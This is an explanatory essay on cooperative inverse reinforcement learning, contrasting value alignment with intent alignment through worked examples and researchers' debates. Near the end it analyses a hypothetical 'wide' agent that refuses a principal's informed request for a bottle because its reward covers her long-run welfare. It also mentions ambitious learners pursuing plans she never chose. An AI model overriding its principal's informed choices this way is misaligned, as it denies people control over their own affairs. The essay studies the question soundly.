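# Whether Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning Formalizes Value Alignment or Intent Alignment

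## Value alignment, intent alignment and the question about assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working on the same problem. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, roughly the problem of giving a machine objectives that agree with what people value. Other researchers interpret the game more modestly, as a model of an assistant that does not yet know what its employer wants and is trying to find out and to help. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has called CIRL a formalization of an aligned agent in a toy setting, where "aligned" means little more than "trying to help". The two descriptions are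 easy to confuse, but they imply different requirements for anyone who builds such a system.

CIRL is the simplest assistance game. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share the human's reward, and the machine is uncertain what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell's group called the players the human and the robot. Below, the machine is the *agent*, since it may well be software with no body, and the person or group it acts for is the *principal*.

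### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the rule and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The designer can write the wrong rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It collects the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

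A policy specifies what a player does in every situation it might meet. A prior is the set of probabilities a player gives to the possibilities before it has any evidence, and an updated belief, or posterior, is the set of probabilities it gives them after seeing evidence.

All of these appear in an office-supplies example from the CIRL paper. A principal wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. This θ is the *reward parameter*. She makes two items while the agent watches. Then the agent, which works much faster, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

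Suppose the agent's prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, so that the average is ½. Ninety of one item is then worth 45 on average, while fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so an agent that had seen nothing would do best by making fifty of each. Now suppose the agent believes the human will make two staples if θ is below ⅓, one of each item if θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips otherwise. She makes two staples. The agent's updated belief is spread evenly over the values from 0 to ⅓, with an average of ⅙. Ninety staples are now worth 75 in expectation, against 50 for the even split, so the agent makes ninety staples.

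The agent could infer θ from her two staples only by assuming how her behaviour depends on θ. This assumption is its *human model*. If she had made staples because the paperclip wire had run out, the agent would have wrongly drawn the same conclusion with the same confidence.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the coffee problem

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring what someone cares about from what she does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in 2000 as the task of finding the reward function that an actor's observed behaviour optimizes. Most IRL methods assume that the actor behaves optimally or nearly so. Even then, the evidence seldom identifies a single reward function, because many would make the same behaviour optimal. Some methods choose one by a rule of thumb, while others, like the agent in the office, keep a probability for each.

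IRL does not solve value alignment by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan of having a machine watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. One is that the machine may adopt the learned reward function as its own. Human behaviour, "especially in the morning", conveys a desire for coffee, and a robot that learns this desire by IRL and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person.

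Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning instead gives the robot a single fixed objective, to maximize the *human's* reward. What the robot learns in the kitchen changes its beliefs about how to do that, so it brings her a cup of coffee. Its goal refers to another person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, rather than to a list of things to want (coffee, staples), and the robot learns what that reward is. Much of the disagreement about what CIRL formalizes is about how much "the human's reward" covers.

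The other flaw is that IRL treats the human as acting alone while the robot watches. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anybody to make coffee. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't model these interactions, so "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" puts the human and the robot in a cooperative game, where the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn.

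### Intent alignment

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later settled on the name *intent alignment*, which he used in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk.

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing her honest best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction. She may fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not know that her employer would mind. She may even build a badly motivated AI while attempting to build a good one. None of this makes her misaligned. Teaching her more about her employer would make her a better assistant without making her a more aligned one, because the word describes her motive and leaves out her knowledge and skill. (In the philosopher's phrase, she wants *de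 dicto* to do what her employer wants, even when she is mistaken about what that is.)

One can divide the work of getting AI systems to do what people want into defining the right behaviour and then optimizing for it. Shah pointed out that Christiano's definition suggests another division, in which researchers first get a machine to try to help and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah and Christiano both thought that getting the motive right was the urgent part, because a competent machine with the wrong motive seemed to them much likelier to cause a catastrophe than a well-meaning one that makes mistakes.

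Intent alignment also differs from obedience. Suppose a principal tells her assistant to cancel everything on Friday, forgetting that her operation is that day. A machine that only follows instructions would cancel the operation, but one that is trying to do what she wants has reason to doubt that she wants this and to ask her. Christiano treated deciding whether to ask as part of the assistant's job. The assistant weighs how much the matter means to the principal, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned.

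He conceded that the definition was very imprecise. Nobody has a settled account of what it means for an AI system to be "trying" to do something, and one cannot simply infer the answer from the objective that shaped the system. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximize it. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to define. Much of the appeal of assistance games is that they define both terms exactly. The agent tries to maximize expected reward, and the principal wants whatever θ makes rewarding.

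### Value alignment and its several meanings

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used "value alignment" for the problem of a machine whose objective differs from its owner's. They illustrated it with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. They also quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In this sense, the term concerns whether an objective matches what people value.

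The entry *AI alignment* in Arbital, an online reference work, uses "alignment" far more broadly, for the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. It reserves "value alignment problem", a term it credits to Russell, for the main subproblem of bringing an AI's preferences into line with human preferences, possibly idealized.

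Who named the field is less clear. In the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had until then used the term "Friendly AI", recalled that Russell suggested the word "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that learning values was the entire problem. Another participant then asked Russell in person and reported that he denied coining the name.

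When Christiano gave "alignment" a narrow meaning in 2018, others were already using the word more broadly. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that the new definition excluded problems he thought both crucial and urgent, such as helping people to understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. He also objected that it seemed to imply these problems mattered less. As a test case, he described a principal who is mistaken about her own values and therefore wants something harmful. An AI that tries to do what she wants is aligned on Christiano's definition. An early MIRI paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and Dai thought the AI would not meet that definition.

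Part of this was a misunderstanding. Christiano meant "wants" in an idealized sense, closer to what the principal would stand by on reflection than to what she happens to say, and he thought MIRI's early definition was practically the same as his own. He also withdrew the suggestion that a definition should settle which problems come first. But he still objected to the broad usage, arguing that if alignment is whatever makes AI turn out well, then nearly everyone who works on AI works on alignment, including someone who makes an AI better at politics so that it does not start a war by accident.

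Bensinger came to think that getting everyone to use the same terminology was hopeless, and that people should at least say whether they mean intent alignment or *outcome alignment*. An AI is outcome-aligned when its effects match what is good, whatever its motives. He wanted to keep a word for this because outcomes are what people ultimately care about. This distinction is separate from the one between what a person wants and what her true goals are, and Dai's test case is hard because it involves both. An AI could try to give a person what she wants and fail, or it could succeed and leave her with lasting regret.

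The terms are still ambiguous. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI safety researcher David Krueger uses "value alignment" for an AI that acts in accordance with a person's values and "intent alignment" for one that behaves as intended. The second definition shifts Christiano's term from motive towards behaviour. From here on, *value alignment* means that an AI's objective matches what people value, and *intent alignment* means, as it does for Christiano, that the AI is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds.

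### Two readings of CIRL

On the ambitious reading, θ stands for everything the principal cares about, in enough detail to rank situations that nobody has yet met. The agent's sole objective is to maximize the reward that θ defines, so playing the game well means bringing about as much as possible of what she values. The agent's learning is then *ambitious value learning*, the attempt to learn a person's values in full. Understood this way, CIRL formalizes value alignment. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes it in those terms and closes with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

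On the narrow reading, θ covers only the principal's aims in some limited task, such as how she weighs staples against paperclips. The agent learns those aims (*narrow value learning*), asks or watches when it is unsure, and helps with the task. It does not model what she values in the rest of her life. CIRL then describes an assistant that tries to help its principal get what she wants without knowing exactly what that is, which comes close to intent alignment.

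The mathematics can look the same on either reading, but the designer has different work to do. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* contrasts a translation app, which is only expected to translate on request, with an agent to which people hand "the keys to the kingdom". If that agent's values differ somewhat from theirs, people may not be able to take back control, and how close to perfect the match would have to be is an open question. A designer who takes the ambitious reading is preparing for this second case, so she needs a set of possible rewards wide enough to contain the truth about human values and a human model good enough to find it. The narrow reading gives her a far smaller learning problem, but something other than θ then has to determine when the agent should leave a matter alone and how it should handle requests outside the task.

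The choice of reading also determines what counts as evidence. An agent that learns a person's taste in office supplies succeeds on the narrow reading, but this is very little evidence about whether it would be wise to let the agent run a company. An argument that no machine could ever learn human values in full counts against the ambitious reading, but it may not rule out a useful assistant.

The name "assistance game" will not show which reading fits a given system. Six questions will, or at least they will show where its designers have yet to decide:

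1. What does the definition of the game fix, and what does it leave to the designer?
2. What does the reward parameter cover: one task, or everything the principal values?
3. What is the agent trying to do, and would it still be trying to do that if its beliefs about the principal were wrong?
4. How does the agent respond when the principal tries to stop it?
5. What does a designer accept along with the *preference principle*, Russell's proposal that a machine's only objective should be to maximize the realization of human preferences?
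6. Whose preferences count, when the agent's actions affect more people than the one giving it instructions?

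## Write the game down and see what the definition leaves open

A designer has to supply eight things to define a CIRL game. The table gives Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of each, with its value in the office-supplies example. The superscripts H and R stand for human and robot, while R on its own is the reward function.

| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the principal owns, and which round it is |
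| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The agent's possible actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward for one step, given the state, both actions and θ | θ for each new paperclip, 1 − θ for each new staple |
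| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1; the lower it is, the less later rewards count | 1, to keep the sums simple |

The game starts by drawing the initial state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, act simultaneously, and then see each other's action. They receive the same reward, and T produces the next state. The players in the office game take turns, which the definition handles by ignoring the agent's action in the first round and the human's in the second.

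The agent receives a reward but never observes it, because its policy is a function of past states and actions only. If it could observe the reward, seeing it once after making ninety staples would reveal θ. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns from the reward, but here it learns about θ only from what the human does.

Fern and others had already described an assistant that does not know a person's goal, in a model called the hidden-goal Markov decision process. They treated the person as part of the environment, whereas in CIRL she is a player who chooses her own policy. A solution is therefore a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward.

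### Paperclips and staples in full

The earlier version of the office example assumed that the human makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓. But she wants the total to be as high as possible and knows the agent is watching, so what should she do?

Suppose she ignores the agent and makes whatever she would most like to have, which Hadfield-Menell's group call *demonstration by expert*. She makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. An agent that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 67.5 and fifty of each are worth 50, so the agent makes ninety staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly ½ and makes fifty of each.

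A human who knows how the agent will respond is really choosing between three final piles: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. They are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ to her. She is indifferent between the staples and the mixed pile when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

Similarly, 92θ = 51 gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values, her best choice is to make one of each, although an expert would do so only at exactly ½.

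A principal with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples to paperclips. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the agent then makes ninety more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, and the agent then makes fifty of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own round but gains her 4.1 on the agent's.

The agent has no reason to change its policy in response. Two staples now indicate that θ is below 41/92, averaging about 0.22, so ninety staples are still the best reply. One of each now indicates that θ is in the middle band, averaging ½, so fifty of each is still the best reply. Each policy is the best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the learner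 expects an expert. Teaching also did better than expert demonstration in their experiment with simulated humans and a robot on a grid.

In the office example, the average gain is small. If every θ is equally likely, only about one principal in nine falls in the middle band, and the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The gain comes entirely from the human's behavior. The agent follows the same policy with an expert as with a teacher, but the total is higher with a teacher because she shows it something more useful. One of the two policies in a CIRL solution is therefore the human's, which designers can recommend but not program.

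The office game also has an equilibrium that nobody would choose, in which the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples and two staples when she wants paperclips, and the agent interprets her accordingly. Neither gains by switching alone, and the pair still earns about 68.3 on average. But if the human uses the ordinary code while the agent uses the reversed one, a human who cares only about staples will make two of them and receive ninety paperclips. Her total is 2, instead of the 92 she would get if the agent also used the ordinary code.

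In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a related general result, that two players can be in equilibrium and still earn less than they would with another pair of policies. He also noted that a game may have several optimal pairs, and that the agent may interpret the same behaviour in opposite ways from one pair to another. He concluded that computing an optimal pair does not solve the game.

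### Two players, one planner

Computing an optimal pair is easier in CIRL than in the general case of two players with different private information. There, each player generally has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and in the worst case the computation needed to plan for both grows doubly exponentially. CIRL avoids this because θ is the only private information in the game, and the human learns it once, at the start.

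The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and one of each otherwise". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she made, rules out the values of θ that would have led her to make something else, and issues the next instructions.

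This leaves a single decision-maker, the coordinator, who cannot see one part of the state. Such a problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In the standard methods for POMDPs, the decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state and uses those probabilities to plan. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible θs. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

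The players don't need an actual coordinator, because the agent has seen exactly what the coordinator has seen and can compute the same belief about θ. So there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends on the state, θ and the agent's belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the result in this form and states explicitly that either player can compute the agent's belief because both know the prior.

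But the agent can only compute that belief if it knows which rule the human is following. If she makes two staples, the agent should infer that θ is below ⅓ under the rule in the earlier example, below ½ if she is an expert, and below 41/92 if she is a teacher. In the optimal pair, the agent knows her rule because the coordinator has given that rule to both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players to follow a joint plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they thought the exercise might help train people to be better teachers.

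The coordinator also has many instructions to choose from. If each player has four actions and θ has two possible values, the human has 4² = 16 possible rules, which combine with the agent's four actions to make 64 joint instructions. With ten possible values of θ, there are more than four million. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives a shortcut. Because the human knows everything, the planner can calculate her best action directly instead of searching through all her possible rules. He tested this on a cooking game in which the agent does not know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds, and with four recipes it ran out of memory. The shortcut took about a tenth of a second with three recipes and a third of a second with six.

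### What the definition fixes

The definition of a CIRL game includes three substantial assumptions: both players receive the same payoff, the human knows θ from the start, and θ never changes.

The shared payoff is the part of the definition that matters most for intent alignment. Economists who study employers and employees cannot assume it, because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell's group drew this contrast and attributed AI misalignment entirely to the principal knowing something the machine does not, since people who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. A CIRL game therefore cannot represent an agent that understands its principal perfectly but wants something else.

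The other two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. When Filan asked Hadfield-Menell in 2021 how realistic it is that the human observes θ at the start, he answered that it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a moral philosopher's account of the human's welfare, it could well stay fixed, but she can hardly be said to observe it, and its connection with her behaviour might be very complicated. If θ is closer to how she feels from day to day, she knows it much better, but it changes.

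Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors have relaxed the assumption that the human knows θ. In their assistive multi-armed bandit game, she learns what she likes by trying things. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. If the visitor chose tea, an ordinary CIRL agent would keep making tea, even though the choice was only a guess.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption, that the human has a utility function for the agent to estimate. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale. If he was right, there is no true θ, and being uncertain about θ does not help the agent, because every candidate it considers puts all values on one scale. The objection has little force against the office game, since somebody who buys stationery can say roughly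 how many staples she would give up for a paperclip. It has far more force if θ is supposed to rank a career against a friendship.

### What the designer has to supply

The definition requires a set Θ but doesn't limit its size or contents. *AssistanceZero* (2025) counts around ten or fewer possible rewards in several earlier assistance games and about 10⁴⁰⁰ in its own. The agent cannot learn a reward that the designer leaves out of Θ. In the office, every θ between 0 and 1 makes more stationery better than less. If the principal would rather have no stationery at all, the agent cannot learn this from her choice of two items, and it will make at least ninety more.

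Hadfield-Menell thought this problem was already visible in practice. His example was Facebook, whose systems had features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. Filan remarked that an agent can recover from a prior that is wrong by a factor of two, but not from one that excludes the truth.

The definition does not supply the prior either. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data about them. For a worst-case analysis, he would consider as broad a set of possible rewards as he could and look for agents that do well on all of them. He also said that work on assistance games mostly lacked a rigorous way to develop priors. This is a considerable gap because so much depends on the prior. He thought CIRL could model both an agent that learns to design one good computer chip and an agent that learns everything its principal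 cares about. In his view, the two differ mainly in what the agent can do and where it operates, with some differences in the prior.

The designer also chooses the human model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* lets the human's policy depend on the agent's belief, so she can choose actions based on what the agent will infer from them. In *AssistanceZero* her policy depends only on the state and θ. This choice can matter a lot. In the cooking game, an agent that expected the human to act as though she were alone failed to prepare the right recipe up to half the time. With the optimal pair of policies, the agent always succeeded. A human who wanted soup made tomatoes, which the sandwich did not need, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn. The agent could infer that she wanted a sandwich because she would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup. This is very efficient, but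 only if the person knows that doing nothing means "sandwich".

Researchers also vary what the assistant can see. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only her actions. The paper gives each player an algorithm, and over many rounds the pair's average reward approaches at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policies would have earned. This guarantee also depends on the human following her algorithm.

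A longer horizon (the length of the game) makes teaching more valuable. The principal at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 once and gains 4.1 every time the agent acts on what it has learned. If the game ended after her own turn, she would have no reason to teach and would make two staples. A longer game also gives an agent with a mistaken model of the human more time to act on its mistake.

### A definition or an analytical tool

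The 2016 paper proposes CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which added a model of human teaching from cognitive science, also describes CIRL as formalizing value alignment as a two-player game. The claim is partly right. Once a designer has specified everything the definition leaves open, the game provides an exact standard of success, since one pair of policies is better than another if it earns more of the human's reward. But most of the difficulty of value alignment is in specifying those parts. The same eight terms also define a problem about preferences for office supplies, which a student can solve in an afternoon. Nobody knows how to write down a Θ that contains a person's values, or a human model from which those values could be inferred.

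Hadfield-Menell's later description is more modest. In his dissertation, he says CIRL formalizes "the base case of assistance games", with one principal and one assistant, and argues that value alignment problems can be *modelled* as such games. He told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, and that he and his colleagues built it by adding as little as possible to the standard model of planning. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020), a paper on games with several humans that Hadfield-Menell co-authored, nevertheless treats "assistance game" and "CIRL game" as synonyms.

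He also told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. An analyst uses one to ask how well the human and the agent would do with a given pair of strategies, under certain assumptions about the environment and the human's possible goals. He separated information about how the world will unfold from information about how to value the results, which he called *normative* information. An assistance game represents a limited channel for normative information, and the analyst can find out how much will go through it. If the agent still doesn't know something important when both players do as well as possible, a cleverer algorithm will not help. The players need more interaction, or another source of information, before anyone deploys the system. In the office, the human has only three possible demonstrations, so the agent can never learn more than which of three bands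 θ falls in.

He did not think that building a system as the solution to an assistance game would by itself do much to reduce existential risk. In 2021, he said, inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty an advanced system would need to represent. In his view, the situation people actually face with such systems also isn't CIRL, because it involves many people, changing rewards, and "partial information up the wazoo".

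### A framework that fits everything

If CIRL is a tool for analysis, it should be useful for comparing alignment approaches whose inventors did not think of them as games. Carroll (2018) tried this in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*. He noted that Christiano's definition of alignment, taken literally, covers the whole field of AI, since everyone who builds an AI system is trying to get it to do what people want. He then showed that every approach in his survey could count as a CIRL game.

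Written as a game, inverse reinforcement learning has two phases. The human first acts as an expert, and the agent then acts on the reward it has inferred. In inverse reward design, the human writes a reward function that works in some test environments, and the agent treats it as evidence about what she really wants. When an agent learns from human preferences, it shows the human two clips of behaviour at each turn and she picks the better one.

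Carroll also included imitation learning, in which the human demonstrates and the agent copies her. Iterated distillation and amplification fits as many rounds of imitation learning. In each round, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for a model to answer, and the model then learns to imitate the whole process. Even debate, in which AI systems argue and a human picks the winner, becomes a game in which the agent learns about her values from her verdicts.

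Imitation learning fits less well than some of the others, because an agent that imitates need not have beliefs about θ or an objective that mentions the human's reward. Carroll brought it into the framework by supposing that the agent copies the human on the assumption that this will lead to high reward for her. That explains why somebody might build such an agent, but the agent itself may contain no such assumption. By the same standard, a vending machine plays CIRL. The customer knows which snack she wants and presses a button, and the machine follows a policy that turns this evidence into the snack. With a suitable prior and a customer who can read the labels, the policy is even optimal, yet few people would say that the machine is trying to help her.

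The label still has some use as a checklist for asking, of each approach, who acts when and what the agent takes the human's behaviour to mean. Carroll could say that an ordinary IRL agent makes no use of the human's willingness to help it learn, and that solving CIRL directly demands an unusual amount of the human, who must have full information and plan around her estimate of the agent's beliefs. Debate and amplification seemed to him to depend less on the human acting optimally.

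*AssistanceZero* uses the term "assistance game" more narrowly, presenting assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF, now a common way to train a model on people's judgements of its outputs, descends from the preference learning that Carroll had counted as CIRL. *AssistanceZero* claims that assistance games remove incentives to deceive the user because they explicitly represent the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal and the interaction between assistant and user. An RLHF-trained assistant might fit Carroll's framework and still lack both features. Whether an agent belongs in the narrower class depends on how it chooses its actions, in particular whether it considers a range of possible goals and plans to serve whichever one is the user's.

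## Ask what the reward parameter covers

The range of possible goals can be very small, like the handful of recipes in the cooking game, or a designer can intend it to include everything a person cares about. The definition of a CIRL game allows both, so classifying a particular game requires looking at which outcomes its reward function scores differently.

To test what θ covers, we can compare two futures that are identical within the task but very different outside it. Suppose the office agent makes ninety staples in both, but in one it melts down the principal's bicycle for the metal. Both futures get the same reward, because θ in that game covers only the number of staples and paperclips the players make.

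### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano distinguished two things people might mean by an AI that learns what they want and helps them get it. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. It might also spend months or years on projects she would never have chosen, because it judged that they served her real aims better.

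A narrow learner learns the aims she is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct something she would recognize as a mistake, but it doesn't adopt very different plans based on what it thinks she ultimately values.

Christiano thought the ambitious project was very hard. People are unsure how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and they answer even simple questions about it inconsistently. He doubted that there is always a single fact about what a person wants. The project would also require answers on topics such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people in them) and technologies nobody has foreseen. He could not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

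A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. An assistant that sticks to its principal's current subgoals seems to give up this advantage. Christiano replied that some of people's current aims are already very general, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they use, acquiring resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An AI could learn these aims and pursue them as cleverly as it can, without settling any question on which people's intuitions conflict. The resources would remain under human control, so people could decide later what to do with them.

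He also thought an AI might know enough about a person to help her deliberate, for example by catching errors she would regret, without knowing what she would conclude. In his view, people with good assistants could also form and carry out sophisticated plans of their own. He expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but he thought nobody understood the relationship very well.

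One reader objected that the argument about deliberation assumes people deliberate safely once someone removes their errors. Some of the safety may come from what they can't do. Suppose a man wants to make himself completely certain that God exists before he thinks any further. He can't, so he goes on thinking, and eventually he realizes that such certainty would have been a bad idea. An assistant that granted his wish would have stopped him from realizing this.

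Shah uses the same two terms but distinguishes them by the range of situations in which the system behaves well, whereas Christiano distinguishes them by which of a person's goals the system learns. For Shah, narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want in some limited domain, and that behaviour isn't expected to carry over to new circumstances. Copying a demonstrator counts as narrow value learning, even if the system has no representation of anybody's preferences.

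The two definitions of "narrow" can classify the same system differently. If someone enjoys her tea for its own sake, a system that learns exactly how she likes it has learned one of her ends. This learning is narrow by Shah's definition, because tea is a tiny domain, but it doesn't fit Christiano's description of learning subgoals. A system that learns what it means for her to remain in control, and applies this everywhere, is narrow by Christiano's definition but very general by Shah's.

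Shah's kind of narrowness comes in degrees. A system that learns what food someone likes is very specific, and one that works out her life goals and helps her achieve them is very general. Shah pointed out that a system whose domain is every possible situation is equivalent to an ambitious value learner that also acts, since ambitious value learning, as he defined it, only identifies the best behaviour. There is no obvious point on this scale where a system that helps with chores becomes one entrusted with someone's values, and a designer could move a long way along it by adding one domain at a time.

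### The ambitious reading at its best

The CIRL paper supports the ambitious reading. It describes the robot's payoff as "exactly the human's actual reward", without restricting that reward to the part that concerns the task. The definition sets no limit on Θ, so if a reward function can express a person's values, some CIRL game includes those values in its reward. The robot in that game would have no reason to melt down the bicycle, because losing it would lower the robot's own payoff.

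The paper also describes an apprenticeship game, in which both players act during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. Once alone, the robot gets no more evidence about θ, and the paper proves that the robot's best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ in its belief. In the office example, the robot makes ninety staples. With an ambitious θ, the robot comes close to Christiano's agent that carries on after the person has died.

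Shah compared assistance games with *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the idea is that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does, and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Shah called this idea "English poetry" and assistance games "math poetry" about what we want. He meant that neither explains how to build a friendly AI, which requires knowing how the system acquires its capabilities. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

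The comparison with extrapolated volition is imperfect in a way that matters for the ambitious reading. Extrapolated volition depends on what hypothetical people who know far more than anyone does would want, and nobody can observe their choices. In a CIRL game, the human knows θ from the start and acts on it, so the two ideas match only if she is already her idealized self.

Shah nevertheless thought that an agent with the right Θ and the right human model would take great care to learn θ. A superintelligent agent with a billion years in which to act would lose only a millionth of that time by spending a thousand years on research. Learning a single bit of information about θ would make the research worthwhile if that bit had more than one chance in a million of doubling the value of everything that followed. People worry about machines that maximize a fixed reward because they expect the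 designers to get the reward wrong, but this agent would have a strong reason to learn the right one.

### A taste, a recipe or a place

The same definition allows a much smaller θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the earlier hidden-goal model is a special case of CIRL in which θ is a particular goal state. The agent knows that the person is trying to reach one of several places, but not which. In their grid experiment, θ was a list of three or ten numbers, each giving how much the simulated human liked or disliked being near a point on the map. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes the starting distribution as one over states and goals. An agent in the cooking game can learn that the human wants soup, but no value of θ encodes whether soup is good for her.

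An agent with a small θ can still know a good deal about its principal. In a discussion of narrow value learning, Shah agreed that a useful narrow learner would need some idea of what people ultimately care about. It should be able to predict, for instance, that they don't want to die and that they prefer happiness to suffering. A human assistant uses such knowledge of her employer to interpret his requests, but she doesn't try to maximize his ultimate values. In a CIRL game, the designer can put this knowledge into the prior or the human model, where it helps the agent guess which appointment the principal would prefer, although the reward covers only appointments.

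### Two agents that both ask

Suppose a principal asks her agent to fetch a bottle from the cupboard, and having it now is worth 1 to her. In the narrow game, θ specifies only which of the two bottles in the cupboard she means. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and the wrong one is worth nothing, so a guess is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent asks first, it always brings the right bottle, but the interruption lowers the value by 0.1, to 0.9.

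In the wide game, there is only one bottle, but θ also covers the principal's long-run welfare. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the contents will eventually do her harm worth 3. Fetching the bottle is worth either 1 or −2, an average of −0.5. If the agent asks first, it fetches the bottle only if the contents are harmless, so it gets a reward of 1 half of the time and always loses 0.1 for asking.

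| | Narrow game | Wide game |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch without asking | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Both agents ask, because in both games asking is 0.4 better than the next best choice. They would still ask if the penalty for asking were anything less than 0.5. Someone who watched the two agents up to this point could not tell which game the designers had written. So seeing an assistance-game agent ask sensible questions tells us very little about how much its θ covers.

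The two agents act differently if the principal confirms that the bottle will harm her and says she wants it anyway. The narrow agent brings it, because its reward doesn't include harm. The wide agent compares −2 for bringing it with 0 for refusing, and refuses. It would bring the bottle only if being obeyed were worth at least 2 to her. A θ that covered everything she values would presumably give some weight to her wish to run her own life, so a designer can include this. But a large enough harm would outweigh any finite weight. If the harm were 10 instead of 3, being obeyed would have to be worth at least 9.

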